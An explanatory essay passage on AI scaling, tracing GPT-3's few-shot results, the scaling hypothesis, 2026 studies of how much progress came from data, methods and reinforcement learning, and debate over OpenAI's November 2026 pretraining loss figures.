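OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 tasks as text. In the "few-shot" setting, they wrote several solved examples followed by a new problem, and GPT-3 continued the text. They did not adjust its connections for the task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 could translate, answer questions, unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic. The researchers had also trained smaller versions, and average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with size. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) points out that accuracy rose faster with size when the models saw examples than when they saw none. Larger networks were therefore better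 at picking up a task from the text they were given, which GPT-2 mostly could not do.

Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether a lower loss would come with better performance on useful tasks. In GPT-3 it did, along with some abilities that could not have been inferred from the loss alone. GPT-3 still did worse than specially trained systems on SuperGLUE, and the researchers acknowledged that its large body of web training data might contain some of the test questions. But the design had changed little since GPT-2, and the smaller versions of GPT-3 made it possible to see the effect of size separately, so scale probably explains most of the improvement.

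OpenAI's forecast about the growth of compute did much worse. GPT-3 used about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have meant about 500 times as much. The people who thought that growth was unsustainable were right almost immediately. The big change was that OpenAI used the compute for text instead of a board game. Piekniewski had correctly observed that the most compute-intensive systems of 2018 played games, but he mistook researchers' choice of what to work on for a limit of the technology.

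The essayist Gwern Branwen made the boldest version of this reply that year in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Branwen argued that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can keep training larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to reduce the error. A network that predicts text first learns which words are common, then grammar. After that, it can reduce its error further only by getting harder things right, such as whether a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase is too big or too small. Such cases affect only a few words in a long text, so getting them right reduces the error only slightly, but it may be most of what people mean by understanding.

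This argument explains how a small fall in the loss could bring a large gain in ability, which the scaling law does not. But the argument leaves out how much compute any particular ability requires, so a critic could accept it and still think that reasoning would cost more than anyone could pay. Branwen could also cite GPT-3 as evidence. Sutton and Hinton had taken their positions a year earlier, with much less evidence.

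### How much came from better data and methods

Companies didn't rely on size alone after 2020. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure what else had helped. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

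Between 2019 and 2025, improvements in data had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute, and improvements in the models had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. The two were mostly independent, so their combined effect was equivalent to about 44 times as much compute. In 2019 the standard public collection contained only pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 the collections covered far more of the web, and their makers used trained classifiers to select the text that would help a model most.

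These figures weaken the simplest version of the reply, that researchers only have to buy more chips. But the experiments were tiny. The largest runs used 10^19 operations, about what OpenAI had estimated for ResNet, an image network from 2015. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selecting text matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think the better designs were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, since networks tend to become unstable or run out of memory as they grow.

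Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a related difficulty. Many improvements help little in small experiments and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a technique saves about 10 per cent of the compute in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If real techniques behave like this, it makes little sense to ask how much progress came from compute rather than methods, because each makes the other more useful. LeCun was right that new ideas were necessary, but many of the ideas that mattered were ways of using more compute.

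Data may be the tighter limit. Patel and Han point out that companies can't produce another internet, and that there is a limit to how selective they can be with a fixed amount of text. Companies already train on text written by models, but the experiments did not test how well that works. If it works badly, the main source of improvement found in the experiments will run out.

Another large gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had about the same loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The scaling law of 2020 can't account for that difference, since it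 covers only the prediction of text. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the previous two years, and that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute, so this is still progress through compute, but it required a method that nobody who made the reply in 2018 had described.

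### OpenAI's loss figures of November 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. This is close to the measurement that was missing in 2018. Pachocki considers prediction the source of the models' intelligence and most other techniques ways of "harnessing" it. Branwen made a similar argument in 2020.

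In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gives to the right token used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent.

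Larger pretraining runs do not seem to explain all recent progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss, so increasing size still helped when OpenAI tried it.

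The recent acceleration doesn't follow from the scaling law either. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the law implies that the loss falls by the same percentage every year, so the absolute drop gets smaller each year. A sevenfold acceleration therefore needs another explanation, such as a jump in compute, better methods or a problem with the measurements.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that the sudden fall is mostly catching up and shouldn't continue at the same rate. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use chips it couldn't exploit before. gw isn't certain that this is true, but thinks METR should have included it. The explanation is plausible, and it would also account for the slow years without supposing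 that deep learning had reached a limit.

The measurements could also be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of code. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, progress in the slow years may look slower than it was. But the change came well before February 2026, so it can't explain the acceleration.

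Jared Kaplan, who led the work on the scaling law and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his own company's loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

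In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation that pretraining never stopped working and had only become boring compared with reinforcement learning. He would still like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. OpenAI's 2018 graph showed how much compute each system had used but not how well it performed, while the 2026 graph shows performance but not compute. Without the compute figures, outsiders can see that the models are getting better at prediction but can't tell how much of the improvement came from using more compute.
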